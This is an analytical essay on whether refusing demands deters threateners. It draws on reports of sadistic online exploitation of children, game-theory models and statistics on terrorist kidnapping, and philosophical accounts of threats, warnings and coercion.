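Police and child-protection organisations have recently described a form of extortion, called sadistic online exploitation, in which many offenders seem to want the victim's suffering more than money. The victims are mostly children, and the best-known network is called 764. 764's leader pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to sexually exploit minors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *The online predator next door* (2026) reported in September that the FBI had more than 500 open investigations into this type of crime.

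The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of such crimes through its CyberTipline. In her Senate testimony, *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, Coffren (2025) said that most people who exploit children online want sexual gratification. Those who commit financial sextortion, threatening to release sexual images unless the victim pays, want money, she said, while the sadistic groups want to terrorise and abuse. *A New Online Threat* (Gallagher, 2026) summarises a report by the child-safety organisation Thorn that also distinguishes financial scams, which aim to make money, from sadistic exploitation, which aims to cause harm.

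The FBI gave a more mixed account in a public warning in March 2025. It said that some members of these networks want to cause fear and chaos, and that many ultimately aim for the victim's suicide, either to entertain the network or to become famous themselves. It also said that motives vary widely and that some offenders may want only sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told Axios (*AI's darkest turn*, 2025) that the motive was simply to become famous in a group by causing chaos.

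An offender who wants fame might stop if the group stopped applauding. While the applause lasts, the motive makes little difference to the victim, because the offender gains from the victim's suffering just as a sadist does. These are the judgements of investigators and child-protection staff who have seen what offenders do and write. Nobody has measured how much offenders value the harm, or how many would still cause it without an audience.

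The evidence on compliance is clearer. Europol's *The rise of online cult communities dedicated to extremely violent child abuse* (2025) describes offenders demanding acts that shame and isolate the victim, to prolong the exploitation. In ClickOrlando's *FBI warns violent online networks are targeting children* (2026), an FBI agent says that offenders use a child's first act of compliance to demand more, and the FBI says that the threats keep escalating. Conceding is worse for these victims than for Bob in his game with Alice, where he can give up $1,000 to protect something worth ten times as much. The victim's concession is itself a harm that the offender wants, and it gives him more material to threaten the victim with.

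But continued demands don't prove that an offender is sadistic, because people who only want money behave in much the same way. In its advice to families on financial sextortion, NCMEC (2026) warns that "Cooperating or paying rarely stops blackmail." Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) says that demands often continue after children have met them. Even if an instrumental threatener's promise not to do the harm is believable, his victim can't trust him not to make more demands. If Bob pays Alice once, she learns that he is willing to pay, and she can ask for another $1,000 without ever wanting to press the button.

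Some financial offenders also break their promise to spare the victim. An older US safety alert, which the National Law Review reprinted, warned that in many cases offenders release the images even after the victim has paid. A purely instrumental motive can't easily explain this if releasing the images has a significant downside for the offender, but if the downside is negligible, a little malice or carelessness is enough to explain it.

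How offenders respond to refusal is a better guide to their motives. O'Malley, a researcher who studies male victims of financial sextortion, told A&E that offenders who want money typically give up when they don't get it and move on to more productive targets. By contrast, Joe Rothrock, who heads the FBI's Dallas office, wrote in a May 2026 open letter that 764-style networks carry out the exposure when victims refuse, and may then harass them in other ways (quoted in PJ Media's *Kash Patel’s FBI Goes After the 764 Monsters Behind the Screens*, 2026). The same letter, in *Dallas FBI*, lists hatred, sexual gratification and a desire for chaos among the motives. Both accounts generalise from cases and give no figures for how often either kind of offender carries out a threat.

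Extortion for money is far more common in the reports NCMEC receives. The half-year figures below come from Coffren, and the full-year 2025 figures come from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* and its later release on financial sextortion.

| Period | Reports of sadistic online exploitation | Reports of financial sextortion | Financial reports for each sadistic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 508 | 13,842 | About 27 |
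| January to June 2025 | 1,093 | 23,593 | About 22 |
| All of 2025 | More than 3,000 | More than 50,000 | About 17 |

NCMEC attributes most of the 2025 rise in sadistic reports to better reporting by technology companies, so the narrowing gap doesn't show that sadistic offenders are catching up. Coffren said that the public, often victims or their parents, had filed 69% of such reports in 2024, so the companies had probably been missing many cases. The categories also don't match exactly, because reports of sadistic exploitation can include offenders who encourage a child to do harm without threatening anyone. Report counts also don't show how many offenders there are of each kind.

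The case is strong evidence that complying with a threatener who values harm may not help, but weaker evidence that refusal can't deter one. If an offender mainly wants the acts he demands, a victim who refuses denies him most of what he wants, even if he gets some smaller satisfaction from exposing the victim. Offenders who expected refusal from the start might be less inclined to target such victims. But a child who has already shared something private is refusing after the threat has been made, when the offender may have nothing to lose by carrying it out.

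NCMEC advises children facing financial sextortion to get help before deciding whether to pay or comply. It also runs a free service, Take It Down, that helps participating platforms find and remove sexual images of people under 18. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests, covering more than 273,000 images and videos. When platforms remove the copies they find, the offender can do less with the ones he keeps, and the victim doesn't have to rely on his promise not to share them.

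## Hostage takers who profit from a refused demand

Governments have publicly refused terrorists' demands since the early 1970s, so hostage taking has a longer record than online extortion. Hostage takers can gain from a refusal even if they don't care whether the victim suffers. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, notes that terrorists sometimes make demands they know a government will reject, so that they have an excuse to murder the hostages and can blame the government for it. If a government never concedes, such demands are safer to make, because the group doesn't risk the embarrassment of having them accepted.

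### What a pledge never to concede assumes

The economists Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to a policy of not negotiating. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, later summarised the game they used. The government moves first and decides how much to spend on protection. That determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The group weighs this against its chance of winning a concession, and attacks if it expects to gain overall. The game has four possible endings:

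- The group doesn't attack.
- It attacks but fails to take hostages.
- It takes hostages and the government concedes.
- It takes hostages and the government refuses.

In Alice's game, she decided whether to press the button in a separate move. Here, the group's payoff from the last ending already includes whatever it does to the hostages after a refusal.

According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge never to concede prevents hostage taking only under four assumptions:

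1. The group believes the pledge.
2. Both sides have full information, so the government knows beforehand what refusing would cost it.
3. The group gains only from a concession.
4. The government spends enough on protection to stop attacks from succeeding.

Sandler and Arce think all four assumptions are doubtful in practice. Governments have broken their pledges. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was ready to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. A government also can't know who future hostages will be, and if they are important enough, it may find refusing worse than conceding. Sandler and Arce suggest holding a government to its pledge through a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding. The assumption about protection is so demanding that it almost makes the pledge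 unnecessary, since a government that could stop every attack would never receive a demand.

A firmer government can make its pledge more believable, but it can't make the group's gains depend only on concessions. Let f be the chance that the attack fails, L the value of a failed attack to the group, and N the value of taking hostages and getting a refusal. As before, G is the value of a concession and q the chance of getting one. The group attacks if

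f × L + (1 − f) × [q × G + (1 − q) × N] > 0.

If the government is certain to refuse, q is zero, so G no longer matters and the group's decision depends on L and N. The table gives invented values for three groups, on a scale where a concession is worth 100.

| What the group wants | Value of a failed attack (L) | Value of a refusal (N) | Expected gain if half of attacks fail | Expected gain if 60% fail |
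|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the concession | −40 | −20 | −30 | −32 |
| Publicity as well | −40 | +50 | +5 | −4 |
| Publicity and martyrdom | +30 | +50 | +40 | +38 |

The group that wants only the concession does not attack. With half of attacks failing, it would attack only if it thought the chance of a concession was better than even. The group that also wants publicity attacks even though it is certain to get nothing from the government, because the siege brings press coverage. It needs hostages to get that coverage, so better protection can still deter it. If its members also value dying for the cause, they gain something whether the attack succeeds or fails, and neither refusal nor protection deters them. Sandler and Arce make the general point that a fanatical group may attack even if it believes the government's pledge not to concede.

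Wanting martyrdom doesn't make a group irrational. Sandler and Arce argue that terrorists respond predictably to incentives. They point out that after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists switched from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. The groups in the table all follow the same rule and differ only in what they value.

### When a kidnapper may kill against his own interest

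Selten's kidnapper, by contrast, wants only money but might kill against his own interest. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, put the chance of this at

a × (1 − C/D),

where D is the ransom he demands, C is what the family offers and a is a constant between 0 and 1. If a is 0.4, an offer of half the demand leaves a 20% chance of a killing, and no offer leaves a 40% chance.

Iqbal and colleagues set out the family's best reply to each demand. Suppose the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing $1 million, and leave the police out for now. With a at 0.4, their formulas give the following results:

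- If the kidnapper demands up to about $286,000, the family should pay in full.
- If he demands between $286,000 and $667,000, it should offer part of the sum, and offer less the more he asks for. At $400,000 the best offer is $200,000, which leaves a 20% chance that the hostage dies.
- If he demands more than $667,000, it should offer nothing and accept the 40% risk.

A kidnapper who foresees this demands about $286,000, collects it and frees the hostage, so if both sides play well he never kills.

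Whether a kidnapping is worth starting also depends on the police. The kidnapper goes ahead if a/(1 + a) times the family's loss is greater than the chance of capture times the harm capture would do him. If prison would be as bad for him as losing $1 million, he goes ahead only if the chance of capture is below about 29%. Better policing has the side effect of making the family willing to pay more, because the police return the ransom when they catch the kidnapper. At a 20% chance of capture, the family would pay a demand of up to about $357,000 in full. Iqbal and colleagues point out that extra effort to catch only those kidnappers who kill doesn't have this side effect.

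The family in this model decides what to offer after the kidnapper has taken the hostage. But if he knew beforehand that a family would never offer anything, he would leave them alone, because he could gain nothing by taking a hostage and would risk prison and a killing he would regret. A refusal policy can therefore deter someone who might lose control later, provided he is thinking clearly when he decides whether to take a hostage.

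Refusing to pay may not deter a kidnapper who profits from killing the hostage. In Selten's model, the kidnapper loses by killing the hostage even if he escapes. Suppose instead that he gains $200,000 from the killing if he escapes, that the chance of capture is 10%, and that capture costs him $1 million whether or not he has killed. Even if the family is certain to refuse, he gains $80,000 on average by taking the hostage and killing him. A ransom of more than $200,000 would make release more profitable than killing, so paying could save the hostage. Raising the chance of capture to 20% would prevent the kidnapping, because he would lose $40,000 on average if the family refused.

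### Hardliners who attack until they get their way

Other economists have assumed that some terrorists never back down. In *Terrorism*, a preliminary paper, Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013) describe a terrorist who may be a "fundamentalist", committed to attacking until the government gives in. Otherwise he is a normal terrorist, who loses something with each attack and may attack only to look like a fundamentalist. The government may be tough and never concede, or normal and willing to concede if attacks become too damaging.

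Terrorists are less likely to begin attacking if they think the government is probably tough, which is the argument for a refusal policy. But after the first attack, the government's expected payoff no longer depends on its reputation for toughness. If a tough government faces a true fundamentalist, neither gives in and the attacks never stop.

The fundamentalist in Ghosh and colleagues' model stops attacking when he gets what he demanded, so he doesn't necessarily value harm itself. Someone who wanted the deaths for their own sake would have no reason to stop. Because conceding ends the fundamentalist's attacks, normal terrorists have a reason to imitate him. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that religious groups are more likely to be fundamentalists in this sense and should fight shorter but more frequent wars than secular ones. They call this broadly consistent with some observations of major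 groups, but the model doesn't show what religious terrorists want.

### Do terrorists kidnap fewer people from countries that refuse?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest statistical evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping. It estimates that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

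Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an average monthly rate. It estimates the dates when that rate shifted, called changepoints, and how uncertain those dates are. They compared the United States and the United Kingdom, the European Union without the United Kingdom, and ten countries known for making concessions, most of which are also in the EU. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers of each group's citizens won concessions.

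| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The gap between countries that refuse and countries that concede is smaller than their reputations suggest. Even after 2001, kidnappers of Americans won a concession in 10.7% of cases, though not necessarily from the US government. By the formula for a committed threatener in the previous section, that chance makes a threat worthwhile for anyone who loses less than about 12% of the value of a concession when the target refuses. The figures therefore don't test a policy of certain refusal.

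*Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a press release from the researchers' university, quotes Sandler as saying that each hostage a government gets back by giving in leads to about one more kidnapping. Sandler is the researcher who argues most strongly for refusal, but he also thinks some kidnappers will ignore it. He said that terrorists had gone on taking Americans and Britons for publicity and propaganda, and that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did.

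Brandt and colleagues also found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't deter kidnapping, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups in the period. Lapan and Sandler's game predicts this result if members of those groups value martyrdom. But the finding is about the risk of death, and the same people might still respond to the prospect of a ransom.

Jenkins is more sceptical about deterrence. He counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database, compared with 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the US think tank New America, covers 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Americans were again the largest group, with 225, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America found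 no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped, and attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

These totals don't refute Brandt and colleagues. Many Americans are abroad and their government has many enemies, so kidnappers might have taken even more of them if it had paid. Brandt and colleagues' statistical result isn't conclusive either. Jenkins notes that many kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. He considers the findings robust, but wants a closer look at other circumstances that might explain them.

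Jenkins also cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. They concluded that jihadist kidnappers often take whoever they come across. They found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, though the press often accuses France of paying ransoms. But they said ransoms might encourage groups to expand their operations generally, which could partly reconcile the studies. If a ransom for a French hostage finances a campaign of indiscriminate kidnapping, paying causes more kidnappings without making French citizens a special target. By the same reasoning, a country that refuses to pay protects other countries' citizens as much as its own.

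Experience in South America suggests that some kidnappers responded to refusal by changing targets. When the Argentine government took a hard line in the early 1970s, the country's guerrillas, who wanted concessions, turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In Uruguay, where the government also refused, the Tupamaros guerrillas continued kidnapping. Jenkins says that many of the kidnappings there were for publicity and involved no demand that the government could refuse.

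He concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping the most. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping has stayed uncommon because police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely. Selten's condition for starting a kidnapping also implies that a high enough chance of capture can deter a kidnapper even if the family is sure to pay.

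### Who survives after a refusal

Researchers disagree about whether refusing demands prevents kidnappings, but hostages from countries that refuse fare worse. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding the United Kingdom), 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones. Captors of all kinds murdered 90 Western hostages between 2001 and 2016, of whom 41 were American and 14 British. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages, 32% of their British ones and 12% of their non-American Western hostages.

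A refusal policy could raise the share of hostages who die in two ways. Kidnappers may kill hostages they can't sell, which is the more obvious explanation, or the policy may deter the less dangerous kidnappers. Suppose that 80 kidnappers want money and kill one hostage in ten, and 20 want to kill and do so eight times in ten. If each takes one hostage, 24 of the 100 hostages die. If a refusal policy deters 60 of the kidnappers who want money, the remaining kidnappers take 40 hostages and kill 18. The share who die rises from 24% to 45%, although the policy has saved six lives and caused no deaths.

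This can't explain much of the gap if kidnappers take whoever they can find, as Loertscher and Milton believe. Most of the difference must then arise after capture, from what the government does or what the captors think of the hostage's country. Jenkins thinks the refusal policy is only part of the reason and gives great weight to jihadists' hostility towards the United States. The British figures fit this, since non-jihadist kidnappers killed only 6% of their British hostages under the same government policy. But some of these kidnappers wanted cash and private parties paid them, so the captors' hostility was not the only difference between the two groups of hostages.

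Evidence from France suggests that paying matters as well. Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists view France much as they view the United States, yet release French hostages far more often. After President Nicolas Sarkozy resolved in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, more French hostages died. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after the failed rescue attempt that marked the change. This isn't a clean test of refusal, because the government never stopped paying entirely and some of the hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them. New America found that 20% of attempts to free hostages from jihadists were fatal to the hostage.

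### The Islamic State killings

In 2014 the Islamic State murdered the American hostages James Foley, Steven Sotloff and Peter Kassig in Syria. A fourth American, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity. The group released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it was holding in the country. New America says France paid the group that year.

Killing the Americans brought the group so much publicity that by September 2014, more than nine in ten Americans had heard about the beheadings. Jenkins says the group advertised its atrocities to prove its authenticity, and that terrorists may kill American hostages to attract recruits. New America considers kidnapping Westerners only a minor source of the group's income, so ransoms were worth less to it than to some other kidnappers.

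In terms of the earlier game, the group may have gained more than it lost by killing an American. But it freed most of the Europeans, so it apparently valued what it could get for releasing them more than the public attention and any satisfaction it could get from killing them. A government that pays also doesn't have to trust the captors afterwards, since they no longer have the hostage. This suggests that paying might have saved the Americans too.

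*Four Myths About Ransoms* gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that the captors of 17 hostages in Syria made no ransom demands until at least November 2013, many months after taking them. They then reportedly asked for 100 million euros for Foley, which the article takes as a sign that they weren't very interested in a ransom. In Selten's model, a kidnapper who wants money never demands so much that the family's best choice is to offer nothing, so an impossible demand suggests that the captors wanted an excuse to kill. The demand could also have been an opening bid, since Jenkins says that kidnappers usually settle for much less than they first demand. The United States didn't make an offer, so nobody can know what the captors would have accepted.

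These killings may not be evidence of a wish for harm. Jenkins names revenge and demoralising their American enemies as primary aims of jihadist kidnappers, and a person who wants revenge values the harm itself. But he also says that terrorists may kill American hostages to increase their leverage over other governments whose citizens they hold. If the group killed Americans partly so that European governments would pay, it was behaving like the gang that beats one shopkeeper to frighten the rest, and it would have had less reason to kill if no government had been willing to pay. Refusal by every government would not have weakened a desire for recruits or revenge.

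Iraq had seen similar killings ten years earlier. RAND's *Kidnappings in Iraq Strategically Effective* (2005) reports that kidnappers there had seized well over 200 foreign civilians in the previous year and killed 15% to 20% of them, at least 15 by beheading. RAND put the eventual death rate at about 20%, roughly twice the rate in countries such as Colombia, where kidnappers mainly wanted money. But the kidnappers in Iraq had released nearly two-thirds of their hostages, so killing can't have been the usual purpose of a kidnapping.

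### Reading motives from the record

Hostage takers can kill after a refusal for different reasons that no database distinguishes. John Parachini of RAND, in his foreword to Jenkins's paper, describes Antonio Savasta, who led the Venice branch of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group. Savasta knew how to plan a kidnapping but not how to negotiate a satisfactory end to it, and killing the hostage was his default. In 1981 he murdered the businessman Giuseppe Taliercio after 47 days. A researcher could easily classify the murder as an execution for a refused ransom or as the act of a man who wanted to kill, but Parachini's account supports neither.

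A hostage's release can also be hard to interpret. Shia extremists in Lebanon held Father Martin Jenco, an American priest, for 18 months in the 1980s. According to Parachini, they wanted the release of comrades in Kuwait rather than a ransom, but holding hostages also gave them influence in the civil war and protected them from American retaliation. They freed Jenco without getting their comrades back, though the United States had secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would use its influence over the captors. They had gained from every day they held him, without having to harm him.

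Researchers have mostly studied the motives that a refusal policy is designed to frustrate. Liu and Eisner (2024), in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, note that earlier work mainly attributed kidnapping to ransom income or political concessions, and that much remains unknown about why armed groups kidnap. The existing figures can show that many kidnappers respond to payment and that others want publicity, but not how many would accept a loss themselves to see a hostage die.

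To find out, researchers would need to know what the kidnappers asked for, when they asked, and what they did after each answer. Jenkins says it would be useful just to know how many kidnappers of Americans made their demands to the US government and how many to families, companies or other governments. Private consultants who negotiate for families and insurers hold most of the information about demands, tactics and settlements. With those records, researchers could compare hostages whose captors were refused with hostages whose captors never made a demand.

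## Whether a harm that would be done anyway is a threat

Kidnappers who profit when their demands are refused look like a counterexample to the policy of refusing every threat. Defenders of the policy reply that a threat is an announcement of something the threatener would do only to influence the target. Someone who would do the harm anyway is just telling the target what will happen, so a rule against conceding to threats doesn't cover him. The target should treat him as they would a natural hazard and take the least burdensome precaution, even if that means paying him.

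If a harm that would be done anyway is not a threat, then people who are not deterred by refusal are not making threats. But then a target whose policy is to refuse threats should sometimes pay, which gives people who want his money a reason to look as if they would hurt him anyway.

### Threats and warnings

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings. He defines a threatener as someone who announces that she will do something she would plainly prefer not to do if it came to it. A landowner who says he will shoot a trespasser is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot anyone. If he says he will call the police, which he would want to do anyway, Schelling suggests calling this a warning. *An Essay on Bargaining* gives the further example of a firm that says it will cut its price if its competitor does, and adds that an announcement of this kind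 benefits both sides if it deters.

By this definition, a weakly harm-valuing Alice is making a threat, because she would rather back down after a refusal than spend $500 on ruining Bob. A strongly harm-valuing Alice is giving a warning. If Bob's ruin is worth more than $1,500 to her, she would rather spend the $500 to ruin him than take his $1,000, so there is no outcome that both of them want to avoid. She is then more like the medieval torturer in Schiller's philosophy of language paper *Is that a threat?*, who tells his victim what he is about to do just to frighten him. Schiller calls this an announcement.

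The philosopher Robert Nozick looked at the speaker's reasons instead. His 1969 essay "Coercion" set the framework for most later work on the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A handout for a university ethics course, *Coercion* (2026), illustrates his distinction with four employers, each of whom announces that the business will close if the staff vote for a union:

- One would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to deter the vote. This is a threat.
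- One doesn't mind either way and makes the announcement to deter the vote. This is also a threat.
- One would genuinely rather close than deal with a union, and says so to deter the vote. Whether this is a threat is disputed.
- One would genuinely rather close and only wants the staff to know. This is a warning.

A strongly harm-valuing Alice resembles the employer who would rather close and says so to deter the vote. She would press the button for its own sake, but she mentions it to get money. Nozick's intuition about a similar case was that a teacher who tells a lazy student he will fail is not threatening him. The teacher tells him in the hope of changing his behaviour, but wouldn't fail him for that purpose. A critic could answer that this differs little from a threat if the whole point of speaking was to change someone's behaviour.

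The handout also describes a robber who has bet that his victim won't pay, so he hopes for a refusal and intends to kill the victim if he gets one. He is still making a threat, because he decided to kill partly to make refusing look worse than paying. Terrorists who make impossible demands also hope for a refusal, but if they only want an excuse to kill, they don't have that reason, and on Nozick's view they may not be making a threat.

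Defenders of functional decision theory and related theories have taken up the distinction in online discussions, using a different comparison. For them, an announcement isn't a threat if carrying it out leaves the speaker no worse off than if she had never made it. One of them points out that it would be disastrous to ignore a bank that says it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage. Here "would do it anyway" means that the bank would still want the house even if taking it could never influence a borrower. It can't mean that the bank would take the house whatever you do, because the bank wouldn't take it if you paid.

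These three ways of drawing the line classify Alice differently.

| Alice's motive | Schelling: would she rather back down after a refusal? | Nozick: does she decide on the harm to make refusing worse? | Online: is she worse off than if she had never asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental or weakly harm-valuing | Yes, so a threat | Yes, so a threat | Yes, so a threat |
| Indifferent: the harm is worth exactly what it costs | No, so a warning | Yes, so a threat | No, so not a threat |
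| Strongly harm-valuing | No, so a warning | No, but she speaks in order to influence him: disputed | No, so not a threat |
| Angry only once he refuses | No, so a warning | No, but she speaks in order to influence him: disputed | Yes, if revenge only makes up for the insult: a threat |

The last row matters most for a refusal policy, because expecting a refusal can deter an Alice who would only regret having asked. Her demand counts as a threat only under the online test, so that test is the most useful one for someone deciding whether to refuse. But the test comes close to defining a threat as whatever an expected refusal would deter. Under that definition, refusal prevents all threats automatically, and how many of the demands people receive are threats in this sense remains an open question.

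Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. Schiller says that a threat changes the target's situation, while a warning informs him about it. If Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him for taking the last slice of pizza, she is threatening him, but a bystander who tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him is giving a warning. Schiller counts a sadist as an especially credible threatener, though on Schelling's definition the sadist would be issuing warnings. Schiller also finds cases he can't classify. In one, a man believes that he will push another person off a rope bridge if she tries to cross it, realises that she probably doesn't expect this, and tells her. When Schiller informally asked people whether a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" was a threat or a warning, opinions were mixed.

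### Paying someone not to do harm

A driver who swerves to avoid a rolling boulder isn't giving in to it, and swerving doesn't cause more boulders to roll. The weather reply treats a threatener who strongly values harm in the same way, but unlike a boulder, she can take money. If Bob's $1,000 more than compensates Alice for not pressing, both gain, and in that respect the payment is a trade.

Businesses make similar offers. Suppose a company tells its supplier that it will stop buying unless he cuts his prices by 5%. If it has found someone cheaper, the supplier should be glad of the chance to keep the business. But he would have been better off never receiving the demand if the company has no cheaper option and would hate to lose him.

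Whether Alice's demand can help Bob depends on what she would do if she couldn't reach him. An instrumental Alice would give up and he would keep everything, so hearing from her can only hurt him. A strongly harm-valuing Alice would press the button anyway, so her demand gives him a chance to avoid the harm, provided something makes her keep her promise.

The comparison with weather fails when a harm-doer can choose her victims, because a town's willingness to pay for protection doesn't attract storms. Suppose Alice has time for only one target a month. She gains $300 from ruining someone who refuses and $1,000 from someone who pays. If she can tell them apart, she will target the people who pay, even though she would have ruined any of them who refused.

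### What to compare the demand with

Calling Bob's payment a trade assumes that Alice would otherwise have pressed the button without asking. Philosophers call the situation that a proposal is compared with its baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a mugger and a drug company could both say "Your money or your life", but the company might be making a life-saving offer.

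A baseline usually describes the target's situation before the threatener appeared. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses the example of a back-alley robbery, where the baseline is what the passer-by could expect before the gunman approached. This is harder to apply if the threatener has been there all along. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave says one day that he will skip the beating if the slave does a particular task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all.

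The handout on Nozick, *Coercion*, says this intuition is weak and the slave owner's proposal is better called an immoral offer. A second handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that the usual course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out whatever the person making the proposal would contribute to the outcome. The patient still dies without the drug company, but the passer-by keeps her purse without the mugger.

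For a strongly harm-valuing Alice, the choice of baseline decides the answer.

| Baseline | What Bob has in it | What Alice's demand is |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no demand | Nothing, because she presses | An offer |
| Alice and Bob never meet | $10,000 | A threat |
| Alice never learns that Bob exists | $10,000 | A threat |
| Alice treats Bob as she should | $10,000 | A threat |

The weather reply depends on using the baseline in which Alice makes no demand. That baseline is right if she already has the button, knows about Bob and is only deciding whether to ask him for money first. In that case, his refusal can't affect whether she does the harm. But an expectation of payment may have affected her earlier decisions.

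Suppose that the button would cost her $600 to buy, or that she would have to spend $600 to find out who Bob is and what he owns. She can expect to gain only $300 from pressing it if everyone refuses, so she spends the money only if she thinks there is more than a 43% chance that he will pay. Once she has spent the $600, she would press the button even if he refused. A refusal policy can therefore deter some people who sincerely want to do harm, if they learn of it before they prepare. It can't deter someone whose preparations cost less than the net gain she expects from doing the harm, such as a vengeful neighbour who already has matches.

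### When the threatener adds to the harm

People can also threaten to do more harm than they would have done anyway. Suppose Alice hates Bob enough to scratch his car, which would cost him $2,000 to repair, but not enough to burn it. She tells him she will burn the car, which would cost him $10,000, unless he pays her. If he pays $1,000 and she leaves the car alone, he is better off than if she had made no demand. If he refuses and she burns it, he is worse off. Philosophers call such a mixture of threat and offer a "throffer", and the Stanford Encyclopedia's analysis counts it as a threat.

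Bob could refuse to pay more than he would to prevent the scratching alone. He would then agree to $1,000 but refuse $5,000, because he would pay that much only to prevent the fire. If Alice knows this, she gains nothing by adding the fire to her demand. But Bob has to know what she would have done otherwise, and she has an incentive to exaggerate it.

### Imitating people who value harm

The most serious objection to the weather reply is that it rewards imitation. If targets refuse instrumental threateners but pay those who would do the harm anyway, an Alice who wants only money gets nothing from Bob unless she can pass for someone who wants to ruin him. If she can, she gets G, so she gains whenever the imitation costs her less than G. When G is $1,000, the imitation is worth up to $1,000 to her for Bob alone, and up to $50,000 if the same reputation convinces 50 targets.

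She could go about this in several ways:

- She could pretend. Schiller notes that merely appearing sadistic or irrational is a strategy for making threats. He cites Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", the plan to make North Vietnam believe that Nixon might do anything to end the war.
- She could change what she wants, for example by brooding on some old slight until she hates Bob.
- She could hand the decision to someone who already wants to do the harm. Schelling mentions deliberately giving the authority to punish to sadists, who will have a motive to use it when the time comes.

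Alice can earn more from a real grudge than from a pretended one. Suppose that six in ten targets believe a pretended grudge and pay, and that Alice backs down when the others refuse. She earns an average of $600 per target. If she gives herself a real grudge and nine in ten believe it, she earns an average of $900, less an average of $50 for taking revenge on the one in ten who refuses, which leaves $850. She could therefore spend up to $250 more per target on making the grudge real, although at present she has no use for revenge. A grudge also suits her better than a general love of harm, because Bob has no reason to pay someone who would press the button even after taking his money.

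Schelling saw a related problem with his own distinction. If a threatener commits herself before she speaks to the target, the commitment changes what she will want to do, so telling him about it is "in effect" a warning. Suppose Alice signs a contract under which she forfeits $600 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. Once he has refused, pressing costs her $500 and backing down costs her $600, so she would rather press. If Bob pays everyone who would rather do the harm than back down, he has to pay Alice and any other threatener who signs such a contract in time. He would then refuse only people who were bluffing.

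### Refusing people who were made to extort

Defenders of refusal answer that Bob's response should depend on how Alice came to want the harm. If she or somebody else cultivated the wish because people give in to it, he should refuse her as he would an instrumental threatener. This holds whether she had Bob or targets in general in mind. They argue that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that came loose by itself, but not one that somebody pushed to make him swerve.

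Refusal makes imitation unprofitable if the imitator expects it. Suppose Alice spends $200 working up a grudge, Bob refuses, and she presses the button. By her original standards, she has lost $700 and gained nothing. If she foresees this, she won't work up the grudge.

But Bob needs to know where her wish came from. Alice might behave the same way whether she has hated his family for 20 years or began last month. He could decide to take her hatred seriously only if it began before she had any hope of payment, or only if she had already hurt people who had nothing to give her. This would make hatred more expensive to fake, though perhaps not expensive enough. If each unprofitable attack costs $500, a record of three attacks costs $1,500. That is too much to spend on getting $1,000 from Bob, but worth spending for someone who can use the same record against 50 targets. Bob would also be paying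 Alice because she had hurt people who couldn't pay.

Alice's wish is even harder to trace if somebody else is responsible for it. A gang leader might recruit men because they enjoy violence, without telling them that this is why he chose them. Each recruit could honestly say that he isn't hurting people for the money, and a shopkeeper who knew only the recruit would think he had always been dangerous.

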